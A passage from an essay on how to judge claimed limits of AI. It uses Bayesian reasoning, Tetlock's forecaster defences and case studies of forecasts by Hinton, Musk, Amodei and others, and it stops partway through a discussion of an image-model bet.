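Someone who dismisses a benchmark score is making a claim that can usually be tested. If contamination explains a model's success, the model should do worse on new questions of the same kind. To check this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark of school mathematics (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the best models of the time did about as well as before. Contamination had inflated some scores, so it was worth checking, but it did not explain the best models' results.

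Epoch's researchers made a similar check with Slay the Spire, which got a sequel in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the raw scores aren't comparable, but the best human players give a rough reference point:

| Game, hardest setting | GPT-6 Astra wins | Top human players win (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | about 95% |

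Astra came closer to the best human players in the game it knew less about. Relying on a memorised strategy guide would have led to the opposite result. Astra may still have used what it knew about the first game, as human players do.

The doubt raised by *Proof or Bluff?* did not last long. About four months after the US contest, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing full proofs. A sceptic who had said in March that models could produce answers but not proofs had made a good distinction, but the Olympiad results contradicted her claim. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second batch of First Proof, a harder test of the same kind.

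Testing a model without human help shows how much of its score depends on that help. With the standard harness, Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, while the best models of the spring had scored below 1%. Even if the builders of the stronger harness deserve all the credit for the other 37 points, their work accounts for less than half of the rise.

The elliptic curves are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear. No human or machine has had the new idea that Butler wants. Mathematicians needed 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29, so even if AI were as inventive as the best of them, four months without a breakthrough would be unsurprising. The lack of a new idea is nearly as likely if AI can have one as if it can't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Elkies's surface is also no longer the only useful one. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist and one of the main figures in the AI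 search, has found several others since August.

The claim that language models succeed only at tasks that can be checked automatically has the most support, but the evidence is against its strictest version. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, well enough for a paying client. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

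The failure rate is still 84%. But the odds of success rose about sevenfold in nine months, partly because the newer models had better supporting software. On FrontierMath, where a computer can check the answers, the odds rose 23-fold in the nine months to September 2026. Two benchmarks can't settle the matter, but the results fit slower progress on the first benchmark better than a fixed limit on what models can do.

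Automatic checking may not be what separates the tasks language models can do from those they can't. Much of AI research produces numerical scores that a computer can read, yet Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence from Epoch's InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate it. Something else, perhaps the lack of judgment that Astra showed in its experiment, may matter more than the lack of a checker.

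### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Scientists faced this problem long before AI. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories, so when it fails, we know only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

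An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption that links a theory to a prediction and can be blamed when the prediction fails. Examples are "the test questions were new" and "the model worked alone".

Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis is often the right thing to do. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's reasoning was respectable both times because he told astronomers where to look, so they could test his explanation.

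In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined an astronomer who predicts a planet that nobody can find. The astronomer says a cloud of dust hides it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he says a magnetic field disturbed its instruments, and he goes on adding excuses like these. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the last failure. *Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to AI and counts the ARC-AGI series as progressive, since each version specifies in advance which skills it is meant to test.

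In *How to never be wrong* (2019), the psychologist Samuel Gershman used Bayes' rule to show that an unexpected result should lower confidence in both the main theory and the auxiliary hypotheses, and that the one held least confidently should lose the most. Someone who is very sure of her theory and less sure of an auxiliary hypothesis can therefore keep most of her confidence in the theory without breaking any rule of probability. On this account, people who seem unmoved by evidence may be reasoning correctly from unusual starting beliefs.

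### A worked example

Suppose a woman is 90% sure of H, the claim that language models cannot do original work. She admits that in a field where a computer can check answers, a model might find a result by trial and error and so appear to do original work. Let A be the assumption that a particular field allows this. She gives A a probability of 20% if H is true.

If H and A are both true, she gives a model a 50% chance of success on some open problem in the field. If H is true and A is false, success is impossible. If H is false, the chance is 50% either way. So before the result, the probability of success if H is true is:

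0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Then a model succeeds. Her odds on H, which were 9 to 1, become:

9 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.8

That is a probability of 64%. She has also learned that if H is true, the field must allow automatic checking, because the model could not have succeeded without it.

Now a model succeeds on another problem in the same field. Because she accepts A, she gives this success a 50% chance whether H is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she stays at 64%, and ten more successes in that field would leave her there too. She has followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though she looks to others like someone who ignores evidence.

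Splitting her belief into its parts shows what changed:

| Possibility | At the start | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true and the field allows automatic checking | 18% | 64% | 64% |
| H is true and the field does not | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| H is false | 10% | 36% | 36% |

She has lost most of her original belief, but the narrow version, in which models succeed only because a computer can check the answers, has become more than three times as likely. She may therefore feel that the result proved her right, which helps explain why a sceptic can sound confident after a defeat.

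Only results from a field where A predicts failure, one where no computer can check the work, can change her odds again. Taken literally, H makes success there impossible, so a single success would refute it. But human judges make mistakes, so suppose she allows a 5% chance that they will mistake a failure for a success. A success would then reduce her odds to 1.8 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.18, or 15%. A failure would raise them to 1.8 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 3.42, or 77%. Her narrower claim is still a claim about the world because evidence can make it more or less likely.

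A second woman starts with the same figures. After the first success, she says that of course models can do this where answers are easy to check, as if she had always been sure of it. She gives the success a probability of 50% under H, and stays at 90%. The two women now say the same thing about automatic checking, and their arguments for it may be equally good, but only the first lowered her confidence in H, by 26 points, to account for the new assumption.

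A third person who was sure beforehand that the field allowed automatic checking would be right to stay at 90%, because he already expected successes there. Marcus says he made this distinction in 2024, which puts him closer to the third person than to the second woman. Even without certainty, confidence in A makes a big difference. If the first woman had given A a probability of 80% instead of 20%, the success would have lowered her confidence in the limit only to 88%.

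The example also shows that a series of excuses should weaken her belief, even though each might be reasonable alone. Suppose models then succeed in two other fields, and each time she needs a new assumption that she would have given only a 20% chance beforehand. Her confidence should fall from 64% to 26% and then to 7%. It would fall less if one assumption made the others more likely, but someone who has needed three surprising explanations should still be less sure than when she started.

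### The defences of failed forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such excuses from real experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them beforehand how much particular outcomes would change their minds, and asked again once the outcomes were known. Those whose forecasts had failed changed their views less than their earlier answers implied they should. They defended themselves in seven ways, which are easy to translate into the debate about AI. The right-hand column shows how someone might use each defense after saying that AI would not prove a famous conjecture this decade.

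| Defence | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast did not hold | "I meant a model working alone." |
| Something unforeseeable interfered | "Nobody could have known that a company would spend so much on one problem." |
| It almost came true | "Without one gifted mathematician, the attempt would have failed." |
| Only the timing was wrong | "The limit is real, and models will reach it soon." |
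| The subject is too unpredictable | "No one can forecast research, so the miss means nothing." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Doubting the companies too much is safer than believing them." |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I said 5%, and this was the one time in twenty." |

None of these defences is always wrong. An event with a probability of 5% does happen one time in twenty, and a model that succeeds with help doesn't disprove a forecast about models working alone. Tetlock saw evidence of bias because experts whose forecasts had failed found these defences much more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had come true. People who get a prediction right seldom volunteer that they were nearly wrong, or that the subject is too unpredictable for their success to mean anything.

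One simple check is whether a sceptic applies the same standard to a model's successes and failures. If she discounts a proof because a mathematician helped, she should also discount a failure in which a mathematician gave the model bad advice. If she says that one success on a flawed benchmark proves nothing, she shouldn't treat one failure on it as proof either.

### Legitimate refinement and moved goalposts

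To move the goalposts is to replace a test with a harder or different one after a model has passed it, without lowering confidence in the original claim. Changing the test isn't enough, since people who learn something from a result often need a new test. Three questions separate the two:

- Did the person state the distinction before the result?
- Does the revised claim forbid anything new, so that some possible result would count against it?
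- Did the person's confidence in the original claim fall?

Someone who stated the distinction beforehand may have no reason to lose confidence, like the man in the example who expected success wherever a computer could check the answers. Someone who thought of it only afterwards can still be right, because a surprising success can help her notice a real distinction, but she should become less confident. Either way, the revised claim has to rule out some possible result in order to predict anything.

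The makers of ARC-AGI do well on the second question. Each new version allows for a result that would count against the view that models lack the skills it tests, and on the third version that result came within six months. But a low score on a new version shouldn't restore anyone's confidence in a permanent limit. Designers choose puzzles that are hard for current models, so a low first score is likely whether the limit is permanent or temporary.

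The questions are harder to apply to "AI isn't reliable enough for this job", because employers accept different error rates for different jobs. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred may be fine for drafting emails and useless for prescribing drugs. The claim is fair if the person making it names the job and the acceptable error rate. If she leaves both out, she can cite any mistake as proof, however well the model does on a test.

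### Two responses to the Riemann proof

Philosophers and mathematicians who disliked the Riemann proof were almost immediately accused of moving the goalposts. Two of their responses show what the three questions can and can't settle, because each response concerns both capability and the purpose of mathematics.

De Toffoli and Duede write that proofs have traditionally given mathematicians ideas they can grasp and pass on, and that anyone with the training can, in principle, check a proof alone instead of trusting someone's word. Many people regard formal proofs, like those written in Lean, as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal and ask for proofs they can understand and share.

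The distinction is much older than the result. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody could read in full. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their unease came from a wish to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubt about it. De Toffoli herself had argued in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021) that mathematical justification depends on arguments that people can share. So both the value and the reason for it were already there before anyone had to deal with Claude. The newer step is to go from saying "this proof lacks something we want" to putting the word "proof" in quotation marks.

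De Toffoli and Duede defend a view about what proofs are for, so they have made no failed forecast that should lower their confidence. If a proof must give people insight, an unreadable one does not count, but that doesn't settle whether AI can write a readable one. Anyone who predicted that it can't would be claiming a limit, and a clear, well-organised proof by a model would count against that claim. De Toffoli and Duede's view also gives no reason to doubt that AI helped establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The accusation would be fair against someone who had said that AI could never settle the hypothesis and then borrowed their definition to say it still hadn't.

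De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is weaker for this proof than it may seem. Nobody will check millions of lines of code by hand, but anyone with a suitable computer can run the checking programs without taking Alpöge's word. That person still has to trust the programs, but the traditional system also requires trust, since De Toffoli and Duede grant that the proofs mathematicians write often have gaps and small mistakes.

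The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is angrier and broader. Written on the day of the announcement, it objects that AI companies value technical validity above understanding and accountability, that no human can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that the companies are gaining power over science without democratic oversight. Some of these concerns predate November. In June, an interdisciplinary group published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which called for open science and human authorship.

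Little of this criticism denies that AI is capable. The Association calls programs that investigate deep mathematical questions "instruments of power" and fears what the companies will build next. Its complaint would make little sense if the programs didn't work. It gives AI more of the credit than Marcus does. He discounts the result because a brilliant mathematician guided the work, while the Association says that no human can answer for it. These objections can't both be entirely right, so it is inconsistent to reject the proof's importance on both grounds at once.

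The statement makes one factual claim about the result, that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib said a day later that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Association could reply that confidence is less than certainty, but mathematicians accept long human proofs, which don't give certainty in that sense either. A standard that applies only to the machine's proof fails the first two questions, unless someone can say what kind of check would satisfy it.

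Its complaint that the proof is unreadable has held up better. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke and that the true length is about 60,000, but that is still far more than anyone will read. Alpöge also admits that most of it is probably unnecessary.

The Association also says that the proof does not advance mathematical understanding the way earlier work on the hypothesis did. Nobody could have known that on the day of the announcement, because nobody had had time to study the argument. The claim could become a prediction if the Association named a date by which mathematicians would still have drawn no useful ideas from the proof. A good explanation of such ideas before that date would count against the prediction, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

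## Does the same bias affect people who expect fast progress?

People who expect AI to improve quickly also have reasons to want to be right, even though many of them fear the result. An AI company's value depends on what investors think its models will soon do. A researcher who predicted early that AI would transform the world gains standing if it does. Some people have built careers and friendships in communities that formed around this forecast, and a long delay would embarrass them. Believing that you live at a decisive time can also be attractive, because it makes your own work seem more important.

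These motives are as hard to measure as those of the doubters. Kumar and colleagues, who accuse AI's critics of accepting weak arguments, apply the same suspicion to the heads of AI companies. They think these people are more likely to have "drunk their own Kool-Aid" than to be lying. But a chief executive might also announce a date he privately doubts. That would be salesmanship rather than motivated reasoning, and we can't tell the two apart from his public statements.

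### Four forecasts and their scores

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

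The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice about training. The advice was bad, because the United States is short of radiologists, and the doctor who wrote in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. But the number of radiology jobs is a poor test of the prediction, because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

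The prediction failed at its five-year deadline. The result at the ten-year deadline, in late 2026, is less clear. Gans cites a 2025 account in which most radiology models looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. Some narrow models do beat doctors. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that an Alibaba model significantly outperformed radiologists at finding stomach cancer on CT scans. Broader models have begun to appear, such as an Alibaba model described in Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). This evidence doesn't show that AI reads the full range of scans better than radiologists do.

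Some people who score Hinton's forecast test a claim he didn't make. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists did not fall. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, compares the forecast with a shortage of 600 radiologic technologists around San Francisco, but technologists take scans and don't interpret them.

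AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly an admission of error and partly the "only the timing was wrong" defence that Tetlock heard from failed forecasters. Hinton's mistake can be explained without a motive. Gans says that scientists often give advice about things they don't fully understand by extending what they do know, and Hinton knew much more about images than about hospitals.

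Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, has given at least three dates for superhuman AI. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Kumar and colleagues report that early in 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes the first and last predictions and argues that Musk quietly moved the date.

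"Smarter" is vague, and the models of 2025 knew more facts than any person. But they failed at plenty of work that ordinary employees can do, so the first forecast was wrong on any natural reading. The newest forecast is easier to test, because a single digital task at which people remain better would refute it. It has not been resolved yet, but Epoch's tests of real office work suggest that a lot would have to change within a year for it to come true.

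It can be reasonable to give a new date after a miss, as long as the miss lowers the forecaster's confidence. Suppose a man is 90% sure of a theory that gives such AI an 80% chance of arriving by a certain deadline, and the rival theory gives it 10%. When the deadline passes without it, his odds become:

9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 2

He should now be 67% sure of his theory, and a second failed prediction on the same terms should lower that to 31%. Other evidence, such as the mathematical results of 2026, could raise his confidence again. But Musk went from saying "my guess" and "probably" in 2024 to saying "will" without qualification in August 2026.

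Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the forecast that is hardest to score. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said it "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

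Whether the forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true depends heavily on whose code is counted and which estimates are used. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the most favourable reading, which covers only Anthropic's own code. The Information asked Anthropic's model Claude to grade the forecast for all code, and Claude gave it an "F" based on some industry estimates. In January 2026, Fortune reported a newer figure from Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, and another 2026 Fortune article gave one for most other businesses.

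| Code counted | Date of estimate | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | October 2025 | about 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | October 2025 | probably nearer 90% than 50% |
| All code everywhere | late 2025 | about 40% |
| Code that goes into production | late 2025 | 20% to 25% |
| Code at Anthropic | January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" |
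| Code at most other businesses | January 2026 | 20% to 40% |

So the forecast was badly wrong for software in general, and came true at Anthropic a few months late. After twelve months it looked more accurate. The blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at the forecast, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he thought AI was probably writing at least 90% of new lines of code everywhere. He added that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written.

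Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that his prediction would come true within six months. It didn't, so his Brier score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42. That is poor, but much better than the superforecasters' 0.955 on the Mathematical Olympiad, because he was less confident in his wrong prediction than they were in theirs.

Amodei's later statements worried Redwood Research more than the missed prediction did. In September 2025 he put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%". In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams", not uniformly. When Patel pressed him in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it had happened "at least at some places", and called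 lines of code a very weak criterion. A sceptic who called a test weak after a model passed it could be accused of moving the goalposts. In Amodei's defence, he had said from the start that programmers would still have work to do.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives him partial credit, while AI Forecast Ledger records a miss. By the end of the year, Cherny and others were handing their programming to agents, but the output of companies in general showed little sign of change. The prediction is hard to score mainly because "may" makes it compatible with either result. Chomsky and his co-authors hedged their example about John's stubbornness with the same word, and neither they nor Altman should get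 much credit for the hedge.

### The complaint about the press

Marcus thinks journalists are too uncritical of such forecasts. They report a chief executive's prediction but rarely mention how his earlier ones turned out. His main example is an article in The Information on Musk's plans for humanoid robots, which explained why Musk wanted to build them but did not examine his record. Marcus also thinks reporters should ask about motive, since Musk always errs in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

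The request for track records is reasonable and easy to meet. Some reporters already include them, as The Information did for Amodei and Fortune did for Hinton, so Marcus's complaint is about how seldom this happens. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* suggests that readers respond to any bold prediction with "says who?".

A fair check has to cover doubters too, so an article quoting Marcus on what AI won't do next year should mention that he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". It also has to compare claims about the same thing. In September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. Marcus mocks him for this because Altman had said in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. Altman may have been wrong about GPT-5, but the two statements are compatible, since superintelligence means far more than matching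 a person with a doctorate.

### A market that may have moved too far

Optimism can also come from overreacting to good news. For example, in the market on P versus NP, the price of a resolution before 2028 jumped from 5% to above 50% after the Riemann proof, even though traders were risking real money. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but had no strong opinion on the new 2028 figure. He thought the 16% price for a verified resolution before 2027, then 37 days away, was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

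The prices do imply an odd pattern. If the chance is 16% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, then the chance of a resolution during 2027, given that none comes before, is:

(0.50 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 40%

Spread evenly over the year, that is about 5% for every 37 days. Traders thought a resolution was about three times as likely in the five weeks after the Riemann news as in a typical five weeks of 2027. That would make sense if they suspected that a company already had a proof. Patrick McKenzie, the writer who drew attention to the price, stayed out of the market partly because he didn't think he had a better "whisper network" than other traders. Without such a rumour, traders seem to have focused their optimism on the near future. If Mowshowitz is right about all the dates, they were too optimistic about the next few weeks and too pessimistic about the next decade.

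### Which way the errors run

Both sides have motives that could bias them, but their mistakes are not necessarily equally large. Most forecasting panels from 2022 to 2026 underestimated progress on benchmarks. People who volunteer striking predictions have tended to err in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that the predictions it checked for 2025 mostly overestimated advances in capability. It warns of a selection effect, because people who expect an uneventful year have little reason to announce it.

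The forecasters behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, graded themselves and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) cites the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, on which they expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 but the best was 74.5%. They were too optimistic even about benchmarks, though 65% of the predicted pace is still fast.

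The record on economic effects depends on what people measure. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, reviewed her own predictions for 2025 in Planned Obsolescence. She found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, as had most of the AI Digest's respondents. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

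Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it. In September 2026 Marcus pointed to weak new estimates of American productivity from the San Francisco Fed. The cautious forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment. Optimists seem to make their worst mistakes when they predict what will happen in a workplace from what a model can do, as Hinton did with radiology. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would get less than twice as much done, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

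Optimists explain the gap by diffusion, the time organisations take to adopt a technology. Patel suggested to Amodei that this was "cope", a comforting excuse. He argued that a capable model should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one that has proved itself. Firms hire people all the time, so if they don't take on AI as readily, perhaps it can't do the work. Amodei replied that large companies still need legal approval, security permissions and changes to old software. He said individual programmers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's tools months before large enterprises do, though the enterprises' staff could use the same tools.

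Slow diffusion is an auxiliary hypothesis, like a sceptic's appeal to contamination. It is reasonable if it predicts something, and Amodei's version predicts that large gains will appear first among the small firms that adopt AI quickly. If those firms had used the best models for years without producing much more, he would have to attribute the lack of gains to the models.

There are too few forecasts about reliability to show whether people tend to expect too much or too little. The closest is for METR's estimate of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which the experts again guessed too low. But most employers would not accept one failure in five, and no panel seems to have predicted how often models would make serious mistakes in real jobs. Epoch found that no model met its standard for employees, but there is no matching forecast, so we can't tell from this result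 whether people expected too much.

Some underestimates come from language models themselves. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Fear of losing a job as a mathematician can't explain Claude's estimate, though it may have repeated the caution of the people whose writing it was trained on.

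### Motives and arguments

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. It is also easy to guess a motive that fits any forecast. In 2020 Cotra wrote a report that put transformative AI around the 2050s, which many people now think is too late. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable, distant date. Scott Alexander answered that she had taken her figure for how fast algorithms improve from the only existing study, so she had little room to adjust it. The commenter replied that she could have adjusted several other assumptions, which she changed in a later revision. Another commenter had once suspected the opposite bias, that forecasters choose early dates because they hope to live to see human-level AI. A third had often tried to correct forecasts for people's motives and found it "actively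 misleading" compared with looking at their statements and track records.

A speaker's motive matters when a listener has to take his word. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI writes nearly all of a company's code, and then its chief executive says that it does. If he would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, her confidence should rise only to 39%. If he had nothing to gain and would say so only 10% of the time when it is false, her confidence should rise to 79%. His motive makes his statement weaker evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it. Similarly, Redwood Research trusts precise figures in Anthropic's published model reports more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because the company has more ways of catching errors in the reports.

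Readers can check an argument from public evidence without trusting the person who makes it. Amodei may profit if people believe that benchmark scores will keep rising, but anyone can look up the scores and judge whether the trend supports him. Marcus may have a reputation as a doubter to defend, but readers can compare Musk's own statements to see whether he keeps moving the date, as Marcus says.

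## How can a claimed limit be tested in advance?

Someone who says that language models cannot do a task can write down, before the next model comes out, what would change her mind. Her own figures then show how far the result should move her, and nobody has to guess at her motives. A forecaster who expects models to succeed can do the same. Either of them has to settle seven things:

1. **The kind of claim.** Someone who means "never" has to say what that implies for the next year or two, because a test without a deadline can't confirm the claim. If she means only that models lack understanding, a test of performance won't help.
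2. **The task.** People who disagree about AI should be able to agree on whether a model has done it.
3. **The date.**
4. **Tools and spending.** A model with web access and $1 million of computing can do things that the same model can't do in a free chat window.
5. **Human help.** The terms should say who may write the prompt, correct mistakes or choose the best of several attempts.
6. **The judges.** Both sides should choose them, and where possible the judges shouldn't know which work is the model's.
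7. **The probabilities.** She needs one for success if the limit is real and one for success if it is not. Together with her current confidence, these fix what she should believe after each result.

Choosing the deadline for a test takes more care than it seems to. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who each took the optimistic side in other bets about AI, once bet on slow progress. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them admitted that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. If past trends continued, they would lose. They could have found this out by extending the current trend to the deadline before agreeing to it.

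### A worked example

The woman who thinks that language models cannot do original work was still 64% sure of this after a model succeeded in a field where a computer can check the answers. Further successes in that field would not change her confidence, so she picks history, where people have to judge the work.

Her test runs until the end of 2027. A model gets a scanned archive that no historian has written about and a single instruction to write an essay on it. It may search the web and use $10,000 of computing, but nobody may guide it or edit the result. Five professional historians write essays from the same archive. She and a more optimistic friend choose three judges, who read all six essays without knowing who wrote them. The model succeeds if at least two judges find that its essay makes a new argument and supports it as well as a typical human essay does.

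She gives success a probability of 5% if the limit is real, because judges can mistake a clever rearrangement of old ideas for a new one. If the limit is not real, she gives it 40%, because models might still need a few more years. Her odds on the limit are now 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.78 to 1. They would become:

Success: 1.78 × 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.22, or 18%

Failure: 1.78 × 0.95 / 0.60 = 2.81, or 74%

A success would shift her belief by 46 points and a failure by only 10. This difference is reasonable because she already expects a failure. By her own figures, the model's overall chance of success is only about 18%.

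Other tasks would have taught her nothing:

| Task | Success if the limit is real | Success if it is not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an original essay from a new archive | 5% | 40% | 18% | 74% |
| Summarise a famous history book | 98% | 98% | 64% | 64% |
| Win a major history prize within a month | 0.1% | 0.1% | 64% | 64% |

An enthusiast who tests a model on writing a summary and a sceptic who tests it on winning a prize will probably both see the result they predicted. Each may feel vindicated, but the other side would have predicted the same result.

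### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives a normal reading for every patient, so a normal reading from it doesn't show that a child has no fever. Mayo asks how likely the test was to expose a mistake, rather than using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable the claim is.

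If the model's essay succeeds, the claim that models can do original work has passed a fairly severe test, because the essay would have failed 95% of the time if the limit were real. A failure would only weakly support the limit, because the essay had a 60% chance of failing even if the limit did not exist.

The woman could make failure stronger evidence of the limit by using four archives. If the results were independent, a model without the limit would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and four failures would raise her confidence in the limit to 92%. But one weakness in the model could spoil all four essays, so four failures would be weaker evidence than the 92% suggests. Using four archives would also raise the chance that the judges wrongly pass at least one essay, from 5% to about 19%.

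Nor does a limit pass a severe test when a small, cheap model fails without tools.

### A bet on pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet one of his readers, Vitor, $100 about image generators. The best one available could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt said the fox was wearing it. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve most such problems, while Vitor thought a real solution would require something close to full human intelligence.

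Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet about image models. On 1 June 2025, the best model would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert". Scott Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

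In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory after judging that Google's Imagen had got three of the five prompts right. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model got only two right, although its eleventh picture for a third prompt was correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff judge the Imagen pictures. They found that it had got one of the five prompts right, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

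The optimists were too confident about the next year as well. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% forecast that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023. Chen's team judged that the best model passed on two prompts. Surge AI still expected Alexander to win by 2025, but asked how well the bet measured image understanding.

In June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, each on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again without ever consulting him. Alexander accepted the complaint and apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

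The terms made for a weak test of mastery. Suppose a model draws any of these scenes correctly only one time in ten. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

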